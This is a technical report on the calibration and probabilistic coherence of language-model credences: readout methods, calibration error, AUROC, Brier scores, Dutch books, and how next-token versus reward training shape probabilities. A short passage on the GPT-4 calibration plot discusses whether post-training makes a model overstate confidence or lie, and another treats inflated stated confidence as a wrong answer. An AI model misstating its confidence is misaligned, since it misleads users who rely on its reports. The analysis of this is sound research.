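# Calibration and probabilistic coherence of language model credences across training stages

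## What credences, calibration and coherence mean for a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To produce text, software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it.

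These are probabilities of text, but researchers often want the probability of a claim, such as that a certain person directed a film or that a patient has a certain disease. Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a claim a *credence*. In this report, a language model's credence is the probability it assigns to a claim, as measured by a stated method. Credences are poorly calibrated if they don't match how often the claims are true, for example if only half of the claims given 70% turn out true. They are incoherent if they are inconsistent with each other, as when a model assigns 70% to rain and 60% to no rain. Modern models are trained in several stages, and any stage could change either property.

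### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which an optimizer adjusts the network to give more probability to the token that comes next in a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model. All later training is post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but replaces the documents with example responses to instructions.

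Preference tuning follows SFT. As *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Training then pushes the language model toward responses with high predicted reward and penalizes it for drifting far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs, without a reward model.

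The newest common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each response, for instance by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives the two kinds of objective in a compact form. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x, and let R be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. SFT maximizes the first expression and reinforcement learning the second:

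$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

The first sum runs over responses that somebody supplied, while the second depends on responses that the model generates. For example, *WildTrace* (2026) sampled eight responses from the model for each prompt during reinforcement learning.

Developers usually follow this order, but not always. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model family trained in the usual sequence of SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, after three-part pretraining. But one Olmo 3 variant skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, and the open model Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO, according to the list of checkpoints in *Represented but misread* (2026). Two model families measured "after reinforcement learning" may therefore have had quite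 different earlier training.

### Three ways to read out a credence

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) sorts the existing methods into three groups and illustrates each with the same claim, that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

- **Stated confidence.** The researcher asks the model how confident it is that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and takes the number in the reply. If the reply is 75%, the credence is 0.75. Papers often call this verbalized confidence.
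- **Sampled confidence.** The researcher asks who directed *Fight Club* 100 times and counts the replies that mean the same thing. If 95 name Fincher, the credence is 0.95. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 0.40.
- **Answer probability.** The researcher gives the model the claim, asks "True or false?" and reads the probability of the token "True" directly from the network's output.

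Answer probability looks like the most direct of the three, but it takes some repair before it yields a usable number. A model can agree with "yes", "sure" or "indeed", and some of its probability goes to replies that neither agree nor disagree. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose adding up the probability of every way of assenting and dividing by the total for assent and dissent:

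$$c(A) = \frac{P(\text{assent to } A)}{P(\text{assent to } A) + P(\text{dissent from } A)}$$

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.60 to "yes" and its synonyms, 0.20 to "no" and its synonyms, and the remaining 0.20 to other outputs. The credence is then 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75.

Keeling and Street doubt that this works. Some of the discarded probability is on words such as "probably" and "unsure", which express an attitude to the claim, and nobody has a principled way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged replies so that researchers can later check whether a model's hedges fit its credences. That is sensible for a measurement, but it doesn't answer another objection from Keeling and Street, that questions with the same meaning, such as "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher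 directed *Fight ...", can give different probabilities.

Sampled confidence depends on a setting called temperature, which divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. If there are only two possible answers and the more likely one has probability 0.75 at temperature 1, it has probability 0.90 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.63 at temperature 2, even though the network's weights are the same in all three cases. Keeling and Street suggest temperature 1, the value typical in training, as the natural choice, with no truncation of unlikely tokens, but they see no established reason why the spread of answers should reflect the model's uncertainty. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, explicitly assume that it does, and call this assumption sampling faithfulness. Stated confidence is also partly random, because the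 number in any one reply is itself sampled. Averaging over many replies removes this randomness but not any other problems with stated confidence.

Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that an output probability describes what text the model will produce, which need not be what it considers likely. This is another, deeper reason the readouts can disagree. Their example is a biased coin; say it lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues ordinary text about a coin toss should reproduce how often people write "heads", which may have little to do with this coin. A model that must predict the toss as accurately as possible should answer "heads" every time, so its output probability for "heads" should be close to 1. The model should answer 0.6 only when asked for the probability itself. Language models also lean toward describing bananas as green, presumably because writers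 seldom mention that a banana is yellow, so the text doesn't reflect how common yellow bananas are.

Wagner and Abend conclude that stated confidence is the only sound readout for probabilities of events, and that much of what the literature calls overconfidence in tuned models is a category error. Their argument concerns what each readout should ideally measure, and it establishes that a result obtained with one readout cannot simply be assumed to hold for another. It does not establish how well either readout performs in practice. They concede that stated confidence is often poorly calibrated, and whether answer probabilities track accuracy in a given model has to be measured.

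### Measures of calibration

Credences are calibrated when, for every value p, a fraction p of the claims that receive credence p are true:

$$\Pr(A \text{ is true} \mid c(A) = p) = p$$

Most studies test calibration on a model's own answers. They take the model's credence that each answer is correct and check, for example, whether answers with 70% credence are correct 70% of the time.

Since few claims share exactly the same credence, researchers sort them into bins, for example from 0.6 to 0.7, and compare the average credence in each bin with the share of true claims. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each bin. The root-mean-square calibration error (RMSCE) squares the gaps first and so weights large ones more heavily. With N claims in total, and n_b claims in bin b,

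$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b)^2}$$

where acc_b is the share of true claims and conf_b the average credence. If a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 and gets 75 right, and another 100 at 0.6 and gets 55 right, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05. Its ECE is 0.10 and its RMSCE about 0.11. Both numbers depend on where the bins begin and end, a choice that papers rarely justify, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out.

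A low calibration error can be cheap. Take a model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 0.7 to every answer. Its calibration error is zero, and its credences are useless for telling good answers from bad ones. The missing property is discrimination. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher credence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

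$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

The constant model has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. AUROC depends only on how the credences are ranked, so halving every credence leaves it unchanged but makes a calibrated model miscalibrated.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the credence and the outcome y, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

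$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster gets the lowest score on average by reporting the true frequency. The constant model gives 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. A second model is also right 70% of the time, but it gives 0.9 to half of its answers, of which 90% are right, and 0.5 to the other half, of which 50% are right. Both models have a calibration error of zero, but the second has a higher AUROC (about 0.74 against 0.5) and a lower Brier score (0.17 against 0.21).

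A model's calibration also depends on the set of questions. A model can be calibrated over a whole benchmark even if its credences are too high on medical questions and too low on geography questions, because these errors can cancel within each bin.

In an experiment by Matta and colleagues, the choice of readout made a large difference. They put 1,500 short factual questions to one reasoning model of the Qwen family and computed all three readouts for the same answers. Sampled confidence had an RMSCE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.83. Stated confidence and answer probability both had an RMSCE of 0.70 or more and an AUROC below 0.60, because they were close to certainty whether or not the answer was right. The experiment sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, which makes them less varied, so the figures for sampled confidence partly reflect that setting.

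Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI had included them in its earlier GPT-4 report.

### Coherence, and why calibration does not guarantee it

A set of credences is coherent if at least one probability distribution could have produced all of them. In practice researchers test particular consequences of this. For claims A and B, with c(A | B) for the credence in A on the supposition that B is true:

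- Complement rule: c(A) + c(not A) = 1.
- Conjunction rule: c(A and B) is no higher than c(A) or c(B). More exactly, c(A and B) = c(A) × c(B | A).
- Disjunction rule: c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) − c(A and B).
- Entailment rule: if A cannot be true without B being true, then c(A) ≤ c(B).
- Total probability: c(A) = c(A | B) × c(B) + c(A | not B) × c(not B).

The complement rule extends to questions with many possible answers. If exactly one answer is right, the credences in all the answers should sum to 1. Someone who bets at prices that break these rules can face a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

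Coherence tests do not require knowing which claims are true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Nobody can check the answer, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should still sum to 1. Researchers can therefore use coherence tests on unresolved forecasts and questions that experts dispute, where they cannot test calibration.

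Some readouts satisfy a rule by construction, which is easy to mistake for coherence. Dividing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" by their total makes the two shares sum to 1 for a single question. The complement rule compares the "yes" shares for two questions, "Is it the case that A?" and "Is it the case that not A?", and the division does not force these to sum to 1. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave the complement rule out of their definition of credence so that it remains a standard a model can fail.

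A model can pass every calibration test and still be incoherent, as the following example shows. The model assigns a probability to each of 400 statements, made up of 200 claims and their negations.

| | Credence in claim | Claims true | Credence in negation | Negations true | Sum of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 pairs | 0.8 | 80 | 0.5 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Other 100 pairs | 0.5 | 80 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.7 |

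Of the 100 statements at 0.8, 80 are true, and of the 100 at 0.2, 20 are true. The 200 statements at 0.5 consist of 100 claims, 80 of them true, and 100 negations, 20 of them true, so half are true. The calibration error is therefore zero, even though the two credences don't sum to 1 in any of the 200 pairs.

In the middle bin, negations assigned too high a probability offset claims assigned too low a probability, so the errors don't show up in a calibration test. That test groups statements by assigned probability without tracking which statement negates which, and a coherence test depends on that information.

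The Brier score does penalize incoherence. It is 0.205 for the prices in the table. Splitting the excess or shortfall of each pair evenly moves every claim to 0.65 and every negation to 0.35, which lowers the score to 0.1825. This adjustment uses no knowledge of the outcomes, and the score would have fallen by the same amount had every claim been false. The philosopher James Joyce proved more generally in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whichever claims turn out to be true. Hofweber and colleagues use this result in their case for coherence. The Brier score still cannot replace a coherence test, because it combines incoherence with ordinary ignorance. Prices of 0.8 for every claim and 0.2 for every negation would lower the score to 0.16, but half of that improvement comes from restoring coherence and half from knowing more about the claims.

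Coherence does not guarantee calibration either. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to one side of each pair and 0.01 to the other, and the side it favors is true 70% of the time. Each pair sums to 1, so if the pairs are logically unrelated, a single probability distribution fits them all and the credences are fully coherent. But they are badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.29. Their Brier score is about 0.29, compared with 0.21 for credences of 0.7 and 0.3.

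Credences clustered near 0 or 1 in this way are saturated, and they can satisfy some coherence rules almost automatically. If a model gives nearly 1 to A, to B given A, and to "A and B", the product rule approximately holds, since 1 × 1 = 1. Matta and colleagues found that stated confidence appeared to follow several rules because of this effect. Incoherence is still visible when several incompatible answers each get a credence near 1, because the credences then sum to far more than 1. A coherence score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the credences are distributed.

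### Whether a model has credences at all

All of this assumes that the numbers measure something, an assumption that Keeling and Street examine. They argue that scientists who attribute confidence to a model generally mean that it literally has a state of the same kind as human confidence, and that this state helps explain its behavior. They consider it plausible but unproven that such states exist. A second, smaller network can often predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true, which suggests that the model contains information about truth. But that information may not take the form of graded confidence or play the role of a belief. Even if credences do exist, the three readouts might miss them.

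Hofweber and colleagues doubt that base models have beliefs, even if their internal states represent the world in detail. A belief is defective if it is false, unlike a daydream, but a base model's internal states serve their purpose whenever they help to predict text, true or not. Fine-tuning that rewards truthfulness could give those states a new purpose and turn them into beliefs. A model tuned for truthfulness would then be making a mistake when it breaks the complement rule, but a base model trained on contradictory text would not. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this argument, which is that human raters reward what they believe to be true, and that may not be true.

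Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system's purpose does not determine how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they track the truth in many matters because it helps. Training a network to predict text could likewise lead it to represent truth. They propose that an internal state is belief-like if it is accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used when the model produces output. These standards can rule out candidates. In earlier work, they tested a published method for reading truth from a model's activity, which was more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

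One can test a readout without settling any of this. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate session, for a diagnostic decision. If the reported probability is the belief behind the decision, then once we know that probability, learning whether the patient has the disease should not help us predict the decision. If it does help, the model used information that the reported probability left out, and that probability cannot be the belief of any rational agent who makes those decisions. Passing the test does not show that the reported probability is the belief behind the decision, because an agent that reports and decides at random would also pass.

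The most recent evidence supports treating stated probabilities as informative, at least in strong models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models about each of 500 cases, wording the request 16 different ways. The cases came from three areas: kidney disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some requests asked for probabilities and others for decisions or bets. From some of the responses they inferred a single hidden degree of belief per case, which they used to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the full inference. In weaker models, stated probabilities were a much poorer guide, and the point at which a model chose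 to act shifted with the wording, such as when the same decision was presented as a bet.

Smolin and Wilder leave open whether any of this amounts to belief in the philosopher's sense. They also found that when two of the models wrote out reasoning before giving a probability, about half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from which reasoning the model happened to produce. For models that reason before answering, a single stated probability therefore partly reflects one particular chain of thought, and not only the model.

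## Why next-token training yields calibrated probabilities and reward training need not

Pretraining and SFT adjust a model to lower its log loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model to raise its reward, and a model earns the most reward on average by always giving the best answer it has. Most of the theory about calibration across training stages follows from this difference.

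### The log-loss argument

The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that response y follows prompt x with true frequency q(y | x), and that the model gives it probability π(y | x). The average loss on this prompt splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x) \;=\; -\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x) \;+\; \sum_y q(y \mid x)\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

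Only the last sum depends on the model. It is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives every response its true conditional probability. Statisticians call such a loss "proper", and the Brier score is also proper.

If the text after a prompt is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.611, the lowest possible. The loss is 0.693 at a probability of 0.5, 0.765 at 0.9 and 1.389 at 0.99, so overconfidence can raise it sharply. The log loss of a whole response is the sum of the log losses of its tokens, so matching the true probabilities also minimizes the average loss for whole responses.

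But only a perfect predictor reaches this minimum. Reliable texts nearly always name Canberra as the capital of Australia, so a perfect predictor of such texts would give Canberra a probability close to 1, while a real model might give it 0.7. Calibration matters because real models are often unsure or wrong, and a proof about perfect predictors does not apply to them.

### Local loss optimality

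A model can be far from perfect and still be calibrated. Suppose that when a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss without learning any new facts, by giving 0.6 wherever it now gives 0.7. If training works at all well, it should already have made a correction this simple. A model is *locally loss-optimal* for a family of corrections if none of them would lower its loss.

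The link to calibration takes one line of algebra. Let c be the probability of the top answer and a the share of these questions on which it is right. The correction multiplies the probability of the top answer by exp(τ), then rescales everything to sum to 1. The average loss changes by

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\bigr) - a\,\tau$$

The slope of this function at τ = 0 is c − a, the calibration gap. An overconfident model can therefore lower its loss with a small negative τ, and an underconfident one with a small positive τ. The function is convex, so when c = a no correction helps. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best correction removes a ten-point error but lowers the loss by only about 0.023 per question. Training has to find this correction among all the other changes that lower the loss.

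*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that next-token training favors calibration. It considers multiplying the probability of every response whose probability exceeds a threshold by a factor s, and measures miscalibration as the size of the slope of the loss at s = 1. If the slope is not zero, a slightly different s would lower the loss, so the model is not at a local minimum. Any family of models flexible enough to approximate this rescaling should therefore finish training with little miscalibration of this kind. The paper also concludes that a base model that never made errors would have to be miscalibrated.

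For ordinary classifiers, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) proves that calibration error is small if and only if the best smooth adjustment of the predictions would reduce the loss only slightly. The result holds for log loss and other proper losses, with numerical bounds in both directions. It still had to be extended to models that write free text one token at a time.

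### From tokens to meanings

A model asked for the capital of Australia might write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Canberra". These all give the same answer, but calibrated token probabilities don't obviously imply a calibrated probability for that answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose a mechanism by which ordinary next-token training could produce calibrated answer probabilities.

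They begin with a collapsing function B, which takes a prompt and a response and assigns the response to one of K classes. B can be any rule, but the useful choice puts responses with the same meaning in the same class. The probability of a class is the total probability of the responses in it:

$$P_x(k) = \sum_{y\,:\,B(x,y)=k} \pi(y \mid x)$$

If the three Canberra responses have probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 goes to various ways of saying Sydney, the model's top class is Canberra, with a confidence of 0.7. In practice, the researcher estimates this confidence by sampling responses at temperature 1 and taking the share that give the most common answer. The model is calibrated for B if these confidences match how often the top class is right.

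Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated for B if and only if it is locally loss-optimal for a particular family of corrections. Each correction raises or lowers the probability of every response in the top class by the same factor, which depends on the model's confidence on the question. This is the algebra above, with a class of responses in place of a single answer. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated exactly when it is close to locally loss-optimal. These results hold for any B and any model, regardless of its training.

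The mechanism also depends on the assumption that training leaves a base model nearly locally loss-optimal, meaning that no correction that is easy for it to learn would reduce its loss much. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a theorem that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then none of those corrections can reduce the loss of the lowest-loss network in a somewhat larger family. Real training does not search the whole family for that network, so the theorem supports the assumption but does not prove it.

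The assumption also depends on when developers stop training. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers care more about the error rate and often continue after the held-out loss has begun to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues use this difference to explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident even though they are also trained with log loss.

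**Corrections and tokens.** A correction acts on whole responses, but the model can only adjust one token at a time. To make "Canberra" less likely as the eventual answer, it must already change the probabilities of its first token. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the required change has a simple form. Let g be the probability that the response will end up in the top class, given the question and the text up to and including a candidate token. The corrected probability of that token is proportional to

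$$\pi(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) \times \bigl[\,1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g\,\bigr]$$

For example, exp(τ) is about 0.64 for the correction from 0.7 to 0.6. After rescaling, the probability of opening with "Canberra" (g = 1) falls to 86% of its previous value, while the probability of opening with "Sydney" (g = 0) rises by a third. The probability of opening with "It's", which leaves the answer as uncertain as before (g = 0.7), does not change.

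A network that can compute g therefore needs only a small addition to carry out the correction. The theorem concerns only what a network can represent, so it does not establish whether training will find that addition.

The mechanism thus requires only that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token, not that it can identify the correct answer. Researchers can test this without an answer key by training a small set of extra weights to map each question directly to the distribution of the model's final answers, then measuring how accurate the predictions are.

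### What the theory predicts, and where it stops

The theory predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly, whether the answer is one word or a full sentence. The argument does not depend on model size. SFT also uses log loss, so the same reasoning applies, but only for questions and answers like those in its training data.

The theory does not guarantee calibration for models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR, because it relies on training with log loss and these methods optimize something else. A reward-trained model could still be calibrated, but for some other reason.

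Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes its reasoning before it answers, breaks the condition even for base models. On a hard mathematics problem, the model usually cannot predict its final answer from the question alone, and if it could, it would have little need to reason. The theory does not determine whether the model will then be overconfident or underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues tested all three predictions on released models, and the results broadly agreed.

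The theory covers only the calibration of the model's top answer. It gives no reason to expect calibration across the entire distribution over many possible answers, because that would require a family of corrections too large to learn. It also does not apply to stated confidence, since a number the model writes in its reply is just more text.

Calibration also requires questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A base model's probabilities follow what people write, and people often write false answers to these questions.

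On text similar to the training data, the theory can rule out errors that cancel overall, such as overconfidence on medicine and underconfidence on geography. If the model can easily tell the two subjects apart, it can easily lower the loss by correcting each separately, so training should have removed both errors.

Low loss on each next token of human text does not guarantee well-behaved probabilities over long stretches of a model's own text. If a model's distribution matched human writing, its average log loss on text it generated would equal its average log loss on text by people. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao (2025) studied models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that the two losses differ. As the models' text gets longer, errors accumulate and make it less predictable and worse in quality. Errors accumulate about as fast in larger models as in smaller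 ones.

### What a reward does to the probabilities

Reward training does not similarly push a model to spread its probability across answers. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, one right 70% of the time and the other 30%, and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives the better answer with probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, whereas expected log loss is lowest at p = 0.7.

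*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) states more generally that, without an explicit term to keep responses varied, any optimal model puts all its probability on one correct response. This is slightly too strong, because when several responses are correct, any mixture of them earns the same reward. An optimal model may put all its probability on one of them, but it doesn't have to. Reward alone still provides no incentive to keep any probability on answers that earn less.

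The drift penalty in RLHF usually softens this. Let π₀ be the model before reward training, R(y) the reward for response y, and β the strength of the penalty. For a given prompt, training seeks the distribution π that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where the probabilities must sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

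$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

and rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The new distribution, π*, gives each output a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that π* is the only distribution that maximizes the objective. In this report's notation, the objective for any distribution π equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), where Z is the normalizing constant of π*, and this is highest only when π equals π*. A very large β leaves the model almost unchanged. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and only the reward matters.

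Consider now a class of questions that the model cannot tell apart. On each of them it gives one answer 0.7 and the other 0.3, and the favored answer is right 70% of the time, so the model is calibrated. Because it has to treat all these questions alike, what matters is the average reward of each answer, which is 0.7 for the favored one and 0.3 for the other. With β = 0.1, the odds of the favored answer become

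$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.1} = 2.33 \times e^{4} \approx 127$$

which is a probability of about 0.992. The answer is still right 70% of the time, so the calibration error has gone from zero to 0.29. By the standard of the reward this is an improvement, because the model now answers correctly 69.7% of the time and previously managed only 58%.

The example works only if the model can't learn to distinguish these questions. If it could, the reward would push it toward the right answer on each, and accuracy would rise along with the probability.

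The table repeats the calculation for other classes of questions to show whether the probabilities keep their order. The last column shows the result of dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 5.5.

| Original probability, equal to accuracy | After reward training (β = 0.1) | After temperature 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.769 | 0.554 |
| 0.60 | 0.917 | 0.608 |
| 0.70 | 0.992 | 0.707 |
| 0.80 | 0.9994 | 0.793 |
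| 0.90 | 0.99996 | 0.865 |

The answers keep their ranking, so AUROC computed from the exact probabilities does not change. A single temperature also brings all the values close to their original levels, although restoring them exactly would take a temperature of about 6 for the first row and 4.6 for the last.

A single temperature nearly works because the reward in this example acts almost like the starting model's own log-probability. The difference in average reward between the two answers is roughly half of their original log-odds. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proves that adding the starting model's log-probability to the reward has the same effect as changing that model's temperature.

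Practice departs from this ideal case in several ways. Someone who can see only sampled replies cannot make the repair, because 50 samples would usually all agree whether the answer's probability was 0.9994 or 0.99996. A reward model trained on human preferences also rewards qualities other than truth. With β = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.1 for an answer that reads better multiplies its odds by 2.7, however likely it is to be correct, and this can change which answer ranks highest. Even where adjusting the temperature helps, the best value varies with the dataset, as *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports.

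Reward training may omit the drift penalty. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) drop it from their experiments in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* because earlier work found that it hampers training. They study GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average.

They prove that each GRPO step increases the average gap in log-probability per token between correct and wrong responses to the same question. A larger average gap need not mean a better ranking, because the gap has no upper limit and training can keep increasing it by widening gaps between pairs that are already in the right order, while leaving other pairs in the wrong order. The ranking of correct above wrong responses can therefore get worse while accuracy improves, as it did in their runs. Temperature scaling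 cannot repair this because it never changes the order.

### Whether the chance of saying "yes" is still a credence

A plot in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated and the post-trained model's were much less so. Some readers concluded that post-training had taught the model to exaggerate its confidence, or even to lie. Damien Laird, who writes about forecasting, at first thought the plot showed that post-training had made GPT-4 a much worse forecaster. He credits comments by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with clearing up the confusion.

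Christiano argued in an online discussion of the report that reward training selects for the answers users want. If a model considers A 80% likely and B 20% likely, the user generally wants it to answer "A" every time or, better still, "probably A". A model that answered "A" 80% of the time and "B" 20% of the time would be right on only 68% of such questions. After reward training, the model's output probabilities reflect which reply will earn the highest rating, so the probability that it says "yes" is no longer the probability it assigns to "yes" being true. These two probabilities differ for most agents, and base models are an exception.

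Wagner and Abend take a similar view, calling much of the reported overconfidence a category error. In the KL-regularized example, a model that answers "A" with probability 0.992 may retain all the information it had when that probability was 0.7, and it might still reply "70%" if asked how likely A was. Poorly calibrated answer probabilities after reward training are therefore weak evidence that the model has lost knowledge or become deceptive.

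The sharpened probabilities remain a problem for anyone who uses them as a measure of confidence. A program that accepts answers above 0.95 and sends the rest to a person would accept every answer in the example, even though 30% are wrong. The argument shows only that a sound credence *could* exist behind these probabilities, and testing whether it does requires another readout. When correct answers no longer receive higher probabilities than wrong ones, as in the runs by Wang and colleagues, always choosing the most likely answer cannot fully explain the change, because that would have preserved the order.

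The argument does not justify errors in stated confidence either. A model that replies "99%" when asked how likely its answer is, and is right 70% of the time, has answered that question incorrectly. Christiano did not expect RLHF to prevent such errors reliably, because a learned reward model is poor at the fine quantitative trade-offs that a proper loss makes. A developer can instead reward the stated number with a proper score such as the Brier score, which again makes the true frequency the best number for the model to report.

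## Why no standard training loss enforces the rules of probability

Next-token training favors calibration, but calibration ensures coherence only on average. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) proves that if a model's credences are calibrated separately for each kind of question, their averages obey every linear rule of probability. If a model's credences in a set of claims average 0.7 and its credences in their negations average 0.4, at least one of the two sets must be miscalibrated, because the averages sum to 1.1 instead of 1.

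Even training that guaranteed calibration on claims and negations separately would allow individual pairs to break the rules of probability. The earlier example of 400 statements was calibrated only when claims and negations were pooled. In Kato's counterexample, a predictor gives every claim a probability of 1 or 0 and is always right, but gives every negation 0.5. If half of the claims are true, both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet every pair sums to either 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1.

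### De Finetti's theorem and arbitrage profit

A credence can be treated as the price at which a bettor may buy or sell a share that pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that no Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a profit) exists against a set of prices if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses the value of the "only if". A model can pass a test of the complement rule and still break another rule, but if no Dutch book exists, its credences break no rule of probability.

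The theorem also gives a measure of how incoherent a model is. Let p_i be the price of claim i and b_i the number of shares the bettor buys, with a negative number for shares sold. A world w is a logically possible combination of truth values, with w_i equal to 1 if claim i is true and 0 if not. The arbitrage profit is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\;\min_{w}\;\sum_i b_i\,(w_i - p_i)$$

The sum is the bettor's profit in one world, the minimum is the profit in the worst world, and the maximum is that worst-case profit under the best bets. The total number of shares must be limited because doubling every bet would otherwise double the profit. This is a linear program, which software solves quickly if the list of worlds is short.

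If a claim is priced at 0.8 and its negation at 0.5, a bettor who sells one share of each receives 1.3 and later pays out 1, because exactly one of the two is true. The profit is 0.3 on two shares, or 0.15 per unit staked.

Dutch books can involve more claims. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to a stock's return landing in two adjacent ranges, but 0.8167 to its landing in either one. At these prices, buying a third of a share in each range and selling a third of a share in the combined range earns 0.011, whatever the stock does.

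The arbitrage profit is also a distance. It equals

$$\min_{q\ \text{coherent}}\;\max_i\;|q_i - p_i|$$

which is how far the most-changed credence must move to make the whole set coherent. Moving 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.65 and 0.35 shifts each by 0.15, and every other coherent pair shifts at least one of them further.

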